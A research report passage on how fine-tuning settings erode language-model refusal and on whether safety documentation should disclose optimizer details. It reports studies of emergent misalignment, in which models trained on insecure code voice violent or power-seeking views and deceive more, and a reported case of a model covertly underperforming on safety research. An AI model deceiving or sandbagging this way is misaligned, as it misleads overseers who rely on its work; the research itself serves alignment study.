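Llama lost no measurable alignment when LoRA trained it on dialogues or mathematics, although the researchers describe the loss as structurally inevitable under their conditions. The same 100 mathematics problems seriously damaged Qwen. LoRA is not a dependable safeguard, because it protected Llama from harmless data but made it worse on financial advice.

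In full fine-tuning, updates usually overlapped more with the sensitive directions when the dataset did more harm. The LoRA runs showed no clear relation between overlap and harm.

### The internal route to refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model can still recognize a harmful request, but that fine-tuning disconnects this recognition from the answer. They measured the scores each layer would give to words that begin a refusal or a compliant answer. In the original model, refusal words scored higher in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the refusal score still rose through those layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher.

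Safety behavior was easy to restore, which supports this account. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Even without retraining, starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with less. These results resemble the experiment in which Zheng and colleagues recovered seemingly forgotten facts by retraining on other questions.

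It is less clear whether the models still recognized harm. A model that begins with an apology is likely to continue with a refusal whatever the request, and ten refusals might teach a model to refuse too often. Multiple-choice scores mostly held up after the repair, but such tests would not reveal refusals of harmless requests.

Two other results suggest that the damage is in the final layers, but neither is strong evidence. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer state with the original model's restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. However, the final-layer state almost completely determines the next word, so this swap would restore nearly any behavior. Guo and colleagues also found that the refusal curvature in one part of the last layer grew 11-fold during fine-tuning, while the curvature for a science task grew 1.2-fold. They calculated the refusal curvature from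 gradients on example refusals, and those gradients grow when a model stops predicting refusals. The loss of refusal may therefore have caused part of the increase.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists, as one existing explanation, that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. This explanation is simpler and fits the same facts. Ordinary training examples never open with a refusal, so each one would make that opening a little less likely. If so, even harmless training data would affect refusals.

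### The choice of harmless data

Some researchers attribute the loss of safe behavior to particular training examples whose gradients conflict with it. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least. After training on them, Llama gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 66.7%, and in the model with the most safety training it did worse than random selection. Selecting examples can reduce the damage, but the low-conflict examples still caused most of the damage that random ones did.

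The ORCA result shows that some datasets do almost no damage. Kim and colleagues compared each dataset with a collection of safety examples and found that ORCA was the most similar. Its similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they consider too low to explain why it does so little damage. The form of the answers may matter more, but neither study varied it separately.

### Emergent misalignment

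Fine-tuning on harmful data can change a model's behavior outside the fine-tuning task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o fine-tuned on code with undisclosed security flaws sometimes expressed violent or power-seeking views when answering unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

A model can do worse on a test of deception while still refusing almost all harmful requests, so testing only refusal can miss the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that the model still refused 98.1% of harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 99.0% for a version trained on secure code. On a test of deception, the model scored 26.9% and the secure-code version scored 50.0%.

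Forgetting may not be the only cause of harmful behavior after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only erased the safety training, the model should return to the behavior of its pretrained version. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model, scoring answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). When asked for its wish, the pretrained model averaged 90, the chat model 100, and the chat model trained on insecure code 78. On a question about an unhappy marriage, the pretrained model scored 68 and the insecure-code model 94. Because the insecure-code model scored lower than the pretrained model on some questions and higher on others, it seems to have learned some of its misbehavior from the new data. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model needed differently formatted prompts.

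The data also influence where the misbehavior appears. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on bad answers in 12 combinations of topic and task, such as medical advice or summaries of sports news. The misbehavior spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that rewriting requests for advice as coding exercises, or the reverse, significantly lowered the rate of misalignment even though the content stayed the same. Comparisons of training settings therefore need to keep both the content and the format of the data constant.

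### Stopping earlier

Schreiber and Goldstein then used LoRA to fine-tune 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, in runs of about 40 steps. Both versions of each model completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions. The researchers counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

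Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned with both random seeds, and both are among the largest. Three others were misaligned with one seed. Larger models tended to be more affected, but so few models showed the effect that model family could explain part of the pattern.

The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In one DeepSeek run, the model had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 with no significant misalignment, but its alignment deteriorated sharply afterward. Across the seven affected runs, the last safe checkpoint averaged 93% of the final skill. It had at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

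OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, so the researchers lowered GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of the skill, and its misalignment fell by 76.5%.

Results were much worse for reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none of the 11 that had a safe checkpoint reached 90% of the training progress without misalignment. On average, the last safe checkpoint came at 39%. This figure is based on the fall in training loss, while the 93% for code is based on a test of the skill, so the two are not directly comparable. The researchers also point out that reckless medical advice is close to what their misalignment test measures, so learning the task is partly the same as failing the test.

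In this study, a checkpoint counts as "safe" if it does not differ statistically significantly from the secure-code version, so some misalignment may remain. When the researchers added instructions that encouraged bad behavior, the early-stopped Qwen model gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time. The fully trained model did so 52% to 53% of the time, and the secure-code version 21% to 27%. In DeepSeek, early stopping seems to have prevented more of the underlying change.

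### Changing the schedule at equal loss

Early stopping limits how much a model learns from the data. A better learning-rate schedule might instead produce a model that has learned just as much but is better aligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for such a schedule by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They tried 29 schedules, including cosine decay with and without restarts, warmups of different lengths, and rates that rise and fall repeatedly. None gave meaningfully better alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

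The researchers looked at every pair of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment, and reported the largest difference in alignment. It was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 test questions, but only about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful behavior and about 4 on 200 general questions. The best of many comparisons will show some difference by chance, so these small gaps are weak evidence of a real benefit. Training loss, by contrast, correlated strongly with alignment (0.84 on the 320 questions).

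This is consistent with the findings on early stopping. Schreiber and Goldstein measured learning with a test of coding skill, and scores on such a test can level off while the training loss is still falling. Stopping at that point sacrifices some fit to the training examples but little coding skill. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a run that stopped early would have a higher training loss and better alignment, as the correlation predicts.

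The search covered one model and one dataset, and used only LoRA. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their schedules may all have led to much the same solution. They did not try other optimizers, sharpness-aware training or full fine-tuning, any of which might lead to a different one.

Even so, the result limits how far one can generalize from Kim and colleagues' improvement on Dolly. Training can in principle teach a model to answer ordinary questions without teaching it to answer harmful ones, and better settings can bring it closer to that. But giving risky financial advice is itself harmful, so a model that fits such data better has learned more of the behavior that the alignment test penalizes. Gentler settings may help mainly by teaching it less. The improvement on Dolly also came with lower scores on harmless prompts. To support a claim that a training recipe preserves safety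 without a tradeoff, a developer would have to report refusal, performance on harmless requests and learning of the new task together, on the dataset actually used.

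## Whether safety documentation should report optimizer details

Neither the European Union nor California requires AI developers to publish the optimizer, learning rate, weight decay or number format they used. A short public record of these settings would mainly help people who fine-tune open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most other readers would learn little from it about a model's safety. Repeating refusal tests whenever the settings change would protect them more directly.

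### What the rules require

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* has the most detailed requirement. Providers of general-purpose AI models must document "training methodologies and techniques, the key design choices" and the reasons for them, and "the relevance of the different parameters". For models with systemic risk, a class defined by high-impact capabilities, providers must also describe "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". An optimizer plausibly counts as a technique or a key design choice, but the annex doesn't name optimizers or any particular setting.

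The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help them comply with the act, includes a *Model Documentation Form* based on the annex. The form has a field for the training process, with a recommended length of 400 words. Its sample answer mentions "gradient-based optimization via the Adam optimizer" and the number of passes through the data in two stages of training. It gives no learning rate, schedule, weight decay, epsilon or number format, so a developer could follow the sample and still omit most of the settings that affect forgetting.

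Only the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU, and national authorities can see this field, and they can request it only when they strictly need it for their work. Companies that build products on the model receive other parts of the form, including the name of any earlier model it was fine-tuned from. Annex XII of the EU AI Act (2024) entitles these companies to information about integration, input and output formats, and data, but not training methods.

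These companies have one other way to get optimizer details, under the *Transparency Chapter* of the EU Code of Practice. Signatories promise to supply further information that a company needs to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. A company could argue that it needs to know the pretraining optimizer and learning rate to fine-tune the model without weakening its refusal of harmful requests. But the promise covers only information relevant to building the model into a product, and it protects trade secrets, so the developer might refuse.

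The code's transparency commitments also exempt most free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, and these are the models that outsiders can fine-tune most freely. A company that modifies a model heavily enough to become its legal provider has to document only its own changes. It could therefore describe its own optimizer to the AI Office without knowing which one the original developer used.

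California's rules don't mention training methods. *California § 22757.12* (2025), the disclosure section of the state's SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must give the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

Voluntary standards go a little further. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, three of which concern training methods:

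- **Stages.** "Are all stages in the model development process disclosed?"
- **Objectives.** Does each stage have "a clear description of the associated learning objectives" or of the kind of update it makes?
- **Code.** Can outsiders train and run the model with code that the developer has released?

Another indicator covers the quantization of the model that customers use. None of the 100 indicators mentions the optimizer, learning rate, weight decay or training precision. A company could therefore get full marks on the indicators for stages and objectives without disclosing any of these details, though released training code would probably reveal many of them.

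### What developers disclose

About half of the 13 companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, a smaller share than in earlier editions. Only IBM released its training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three of the 34 indicators on data, computing power, methods and other resources, while Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. Optimizer details are therefore a small part of the training information missing from the public record.

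Developers of open-weight models sometimes disclose more. The OLMo 2 technical report gives Adam's epsilon and explains why the team changed it, and Kimi K2's developers disclosed that they trained it with Muon. But the details are often incomplete. When Bordt and colleagues estimated how much of its early training Llama 3 405B retains, they had a published learning rate but assumed a value for the weight decay.

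Disclosure is uneven among the smaller models that people share online. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them. The hyperparameter field was filled for 25.4% of the models and the safety risk assessment for 9.8%. A separate field for information about training was empty for all of them. The 25.4% figure may overstate the share of models with useful training settings listed, because "hyperparameter" can also refer to a design choice such as the number of layers.

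*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined model cards, the short descriptions developers publish with their models. The cards reported some hyperparameters and fine-tuning procedures, but not how developers made the development process reproducible.

Many model cards have more serious gaps than a missing weight decay value. In a review of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% covered technical topics, while safety-critical topics often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that safety sections often warn of harmful output without describing the tests used, the failures observed or the conditions under which safety degrades. A developer who has time to improve only one part of such a card should improve its description of the safety tests.

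### Releasing the optimizer's state

Developers rarely release the optimizer's state with the weights. Releasing it would disclose settings such as the learning rate and weight decay, which PyTorch saves in the same file as the optimizer's running averages. But the file is large, because AdamW's averages in fp32 take up four times as much space as the weights in bf16.

The average squared gradient is the more useful of the two averages, and Continual Adam uses it to reduce forgetting. A developer could release only this average, stored in eight bits, at half the size of the bf16 weights. The crudest 8-bit format would not be good enough, because AdamW runs that used it diverged in experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

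Even this smaller file would probably not help many users. With a decay constant of 0.95, common in language-model pretraining, the average covers only about the last 20 steps, so someone with similar text could estimate it by computing gradients on a few dozen batches without changing the weights. Nobody has yet tested directly whether keeping the state makes a language model forget less for the same amount of new learning. For now, the evidence favors publishing the settings over the state.

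Checkpoints saved before the learning rate's final decay may be more useful. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how DeepSeek continued pretraining one of its models from such a checkpoint on 6 trillion tokens. With 30% old data mixed in, the model became much better at writing code and kept most of its other language abilities. Outsiders can copy this approach only if the developer releases a pre-decay checkpoint and reports its learning rate.

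### Checking a published recipe

Outsiders can check a recipe if it is complete enough to follow. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published one for the preference-training (DPO) stage of its OLMo-2-1B model, along with the weights from before and after. Shiromani ran the stage again with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss | DPO averaged over answer length, with a strength constant of 5 |
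| Data | 378,301 pairs of answers, used once |
| Optimizer | AdamW, with decay constants 0.9 and 0.999 and epsilon $10^{-8}$ |
| Learning rate | 0.0000025 at its peak, with a warmup over 10% of the run and then a linear fall |
| Batch size | 128 pairs |
| Weight decay | 0 |
| Maximum length | 2,048 tokens |

Two re-runs with the data in different orders moved the weights 0.9% and 0.3% further than the original run. Their leverage, which measures how strongly a weight change of a given size affects the model's predictions, was within 4% of the original run's. Each run took 8.6 hours on two H100 chips.

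The published description was nearly complete, but it did not mention gradient clipping, which limits the size of unusually large gradients, so Shiromani assumed the training software's default of no clipping. In a later experiment with a different loss, one gradient was more than 20 times the usual size, and Shiromani had to exclude the next checkpoint. A setting that seems too minor to report can change the outcome of a run.

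The released files allow a partial check even without a re-run. In the two re-runs, which kept an fp32 master copy of the weights, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to their starting values after rounding to bf16. The figure for the released model was 47.9%, which suggests that the original run also kept a master copy and rounded only at the end. In a smaller model trained without a master copy at twice this learning rate, 91% of the weights never changed.

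Shiromani also changed parts of the recipe one or two at a time and measured leverage after the weights had moved the same distance. These runs lasted 600 to 800 steps, compared with 2,955 in the full recipe.

| Change to the recipe | Leverage compared with the full recipe |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO loss and strength constant | 5.5 to 7.3 times lower |
| Different preference data | 1.8 times lower |
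| Maximum length of 768 tokens | about the same |
| Constant learning rate | 1.1 to 1.2 times lower |
| Constant learning rate and batches of 8 | 4.1 to 5.4 times lower |

Batch size had a larger effect than the choice of data, yet a short description of a training stage would usually cover the data and could easily omit the batch size. The effect of batch size depended on the loss, however. In a smaller model trained with the standard loss, switching between batches of 8 and 128 made little difference. Readers therefore can't assume that each reported setting has a fixed effect.

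This is good evidence that someone can reproduce a training stage from a public recipe. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Shiromani compared weights and next-token predictions, not refusals or old abilities. It also covers only one short stage of a small model. Re-running a frontier model's pretraining would cost far too much for most auditors, but they could re-run short fine-tuning stages or check records against saved checkpoints.

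### What people who fine-tune a model would gain

Knowing the pretraining optimizer is useful because fine-tuning an AdamW-pretrained model with AdamW usually causes the least forgetting. Results for Muon-pretrained models are mixed, so users would still need to try both optimizers. Different stages of a chat model's training may use different optimizers. The experiments on matching optimizers started from base models, so they do not show whether someone fine-tuning a chat model should match the optimizer from pretraining or from the most recent stage. A record would therefore need to list the optimizer for each stage.

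Reporting the pretraining learning rate helps people who want to continue training the model on a large body of text. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend raising the learning rate to around the maximum used in pretraining, then lowering it to around the minimum. A lower peak reduces forgetting, but the model learns the new text less well. Without the old rates, a user has to find a starting point by trial and error.

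Researchers can also use published settings to explain odd results. Bergsma and colleagues needed Meta's published schedule to work out why late training on school mathematics may have failed to help Llama 3 405B. Outsiders who knew only which data Meta had used might have concluded that large models don't benefit from such training.

Users can manage without this information by trying several optimizers and learning rates and testing the model's old abilities after each run. Documenting it would save them some of that work and make a poor first choice less likely. The benefit is modest, and smallest for well-funded teams that would run the tests anyway.

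When only the developer fine-tunes a closed model, the public has little direct use for the settings. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through a hosted service, where the service's defaults matter more. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, prevented most of GPT-4o's misalignment by lowering the learning rate in OpenAI's service. Customers would benefit from seeing the default learning rate and how refusal changes at several rates.

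### Objections to reporting

Sending a released model dangerous requests is a better way to learn whether it refuses them than reading its learning rate, because optimizer settings are only indirect evidence of behavior. The data can also matter more than the settings, as Kim and colleagues found when two sets of ordinary examples had very different effects on refusal.

A test describes a model only as it was when tested, and people who download a model often change it. Two models that refuse equally well now may differ after further training, and Xu's experiment with copied momentum suggests that the optimizer's state can contribute to the difference. Tests also miss behaviors that nobody thought to test. A refusal test alone would have missed the deception that Schreiber and Goldstein found in GPT-4o after training on insecure code. The optimizer settings would not have revealed it either,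 so this example supports broader testing more than it supports reporting optimizer details.

A second objection is that most evidence on optimizers and forgetting comes from models with at most a few billion weights. Many experiments used models with fewer than 600 million, and some results changed with model size or the length of pretraining. This is a good reason not to set legal limits on learning rates or rate a model's safety by its optimizer. It is a weaker argument against keeping records, which are easy to keep. Records from large runs, combined with tests before and after fine-tuning, would also help show whether the small-model results hold for larger models.

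Developers may regard optimizer settings as trade secrets. Finding a good learning-rate schedule for a very large model can take many expensive trial runs, and a competitor could save money by copying it. The optimizer's name reveals much less, especially if it is a public method such as AdamW or Muon. In the transparency index, IBM received every point for disclosures about data, computing power and methods, while several companies received almost none. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of this variation comes from the companies' own choices. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and may lose less by being open than a company competing to build the most capable model.

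Existing rules allow for secrecy. The EU authorities that receive model documentation must keep it confidential. California law lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and keep the full version for five years. Developers could treat a public record of optimizer details the same way, naming the optimizer and withholding the exact schedule but keeping a copy of it.

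Some details could also help people misuse a model. If a developer reported that it had removed dangerous knowledge by unlearning, at a low learning rate and without a master copy, a reader could infer from Yuan and Yuan's results that compressing the model to four bits might bring the knowledge back. Anyone with the weights can try that without being told, so secrecy offers little protection. The developer would do better to test the compressed model before release and repair it if necessary.

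Few readers of a safety document could judge risk from an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, and some could mistake a low fine-tuning learning rate for a sign of caution. The developer may only have trained for longer, or, if the run had no master copy of the weights, rounding may have erased much of the training. Putting the settings in a technical appendix and the test results in the main text would serve both specialists and general readers.

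Written records can also be wrong. Singh misjudged SmolVLA's number format from reading the code. In one codebase that Yuan and Yuan examined, the format depends on the number of GPUs. Training software should therefore write the record automatically from the running job, including the number format actually used for the weights.

Even complete records may not explain a model's behavior. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company had not found the exact cause in training. The report does not implicate the optimizer. OpenAI presumably had far more detailed records than any model card would contain, so outsiders would have been unlikely to find the cause from published settings. Records can still make some explanations easier to test.

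### Which settings to include

A useful record could fit on one page, with a few lines for each training stage. The table lists the main details it could include and the evidence for each.

| Item | Evidence for including it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer for each stage | Liu and colleagues found the least forgetting when fine-tuning used the pretraining optimizer | Mixed results for models pretrained with Muon |
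| Peak and final pretraining learning rates, and length of decay | Watts and colleagues reduced later forgetting with higher peaks and shorter decays; Ibrahim and colleagues base their advice on the old rates | Most tests of forgetting used models with 60 million weights |
| Pretraining tokens per weight | Springer, Goyal and colleagues found heavily trained models more fragile | No overtraining seen at seven billion weights |
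| Pretraining weight decay | Han, Bordt and colleagues found that it changed how well models learned later | Its effect on forgetting is unclear |
| Fine-tuning learning rate, batch size and number of steps | Kim and colleagues cut harmful answers from 16% to 5% by tuning the settings | The tuned models did worse on harmless prompts |
| Epsilon, with any separate value for the output layer | Han, Song and Park prevented 39% to 68% of forgetting by raising it in that layer | Much smaller benefit with English instructions |
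| Storage format during training, and whether a master copy existed | Singh found large losses of learning without one; Yuan and Yuan found effects on both removed and retained knowledge | Few tests of ordinary forgetting |
| Format of the released weights | Sahai and colleagues found that export erased most of one model's fine-tuning changes | Depends strongly on the model and learning rate |
| Whether each stage kept or reset the optimizer's state | Takahashi and colleagues found an effect over the first few updates | Ibrahim and colleagues found no lasting difference in a long run |

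The optimizer, the learning rates and the two number formats have the strongest case for being included in safety documentation. The formats are worth reporting because a developer can state them in a few words, and a mistake in them can undo training without showing up clearly in the loss. Epsilon is also worth reporting because popular training programs use different defaults, and users may not notice which one they have.

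Reporting whether the optimizer's state carried over is a lower priority for long stages, because the old averages fade. It matters more when a stage lasts only a few hundred steps and uses a decay constant of 0.999, and the record should then give the constant too.

Pretraining settings help users plan what they do next with the model. Settings from the developer's own fine-tuning help others reproduce or audit that stage, but they add little to what a test would show about the model's current refusal behavior. A developer who wants to publish only a few lines for users should therefore start with the pretraining settings.

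### Comparing the options

**Full publication** would include the training code, all settings and intermediate checkpoints. It would help researchers most, as the OLMo re-runs show, and would let them discover that details matter even when nobody had thought to put them on a form. It would also expose the most commercial information. Few large companies seem likely to choose it voluntarily, given that IBM was the only company in the 2025 index to release its training code.

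**Disclosure only to regulators or auditors** protects trade secrets and already has a legal basis in the EU. An authority could compare the settings and test results of many large models, which no outside researcher can do now. But the authority would have to request the information for a specific purpose and have staff who could interpret it, and people who fine-tune the models would not see it.

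The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes companies and civil society groups, argues in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that private disclosure cannot build the trust that public transparency does. That argument is stronger for a model's effects on society than for training details such as weight decay. If an auditor finds that a change of optimizer weakened refusal, the public needs to know about the weaker refusal but does not need the exact settings.

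Developers could name the optimizer in a public system card and give regulators the full schedule in a confidential report. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for both kinds of disclosure about models that developers use inside the company. It covers capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, but has no separate category for training settings.

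A short public record of optimizer details would take little effort to produce and would reach the people most able to use it. It would be most valuable for open-weight models, including those that the EU code exempts. A law may not be necessary, because the transparency index has prompted disclosure before. In its 2024 edition, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators in 2025, so adding one on optimizer settings would be easy. However, the index's influence may be declining, as only 7 of the 23 companies contacted in 2025 submitted reports, compared with 14 the year before.

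Requiring developers to repeat safety tests when training settings change would address the risk to users most directly. The requirement could apply to a new optimizer, a different learning rate or batch size, or a new number format for training or release. Developers would have to test the exact file that users will run, because rounding or compression can reverse earlier training. Refusal tests also cost much less than training a model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, standard settings led to harmful answers to 83 of 520 requests, and tuned settings led to 24. A test of this size easily detects that difference, but it would not reliably detect a rise from 2% to 3%, which is only about five requests. Developers would need more prompts to catch such small changes.

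Existing rules are a starting point for requiring developers to report optimizer details, but they do not require it themselves. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice commit to updating their documentation when a model changes and keeping old versions of it for ten years, which would help investigators trace a problem. California law requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and they could include changes of optimizer or precision in their criteria. However, the assessments the law requires concern catastrophic risks, so they might not cover a general loss of refusal behavior.

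Requiring the original developer to test the model also can't cover what others do after downloading it. They would have to repeat the tests themselves, which requires the same prompts and scoring method. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies enabled outsiders to reproduce its tests of safety mitigations. Publishing the prompts and scoring method, perhaps with some prompts held back so that nobody can train on them, would help downstream users more than publishing the optimizer settings.

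Before releasing a model, developers could also test how well it still refuses harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. They might train copies on a few standard datasets, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at several learning rates, and report refusal, performance on harmless prompts and new-task scores. Springer, Lee and colleagues found that the same harmless data could damage one small model's alignment and leave another's intact. A user choosing between those models would learn more from that result than from the names of their pretraining optimizers.

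For open-weight models, the best combination is a one-page public record, a reproducible refusal test and results from a few standard fine-tuning runs. For closed models, retesting after each change matters most, and developers can give auditors the detailed settings in confidence.
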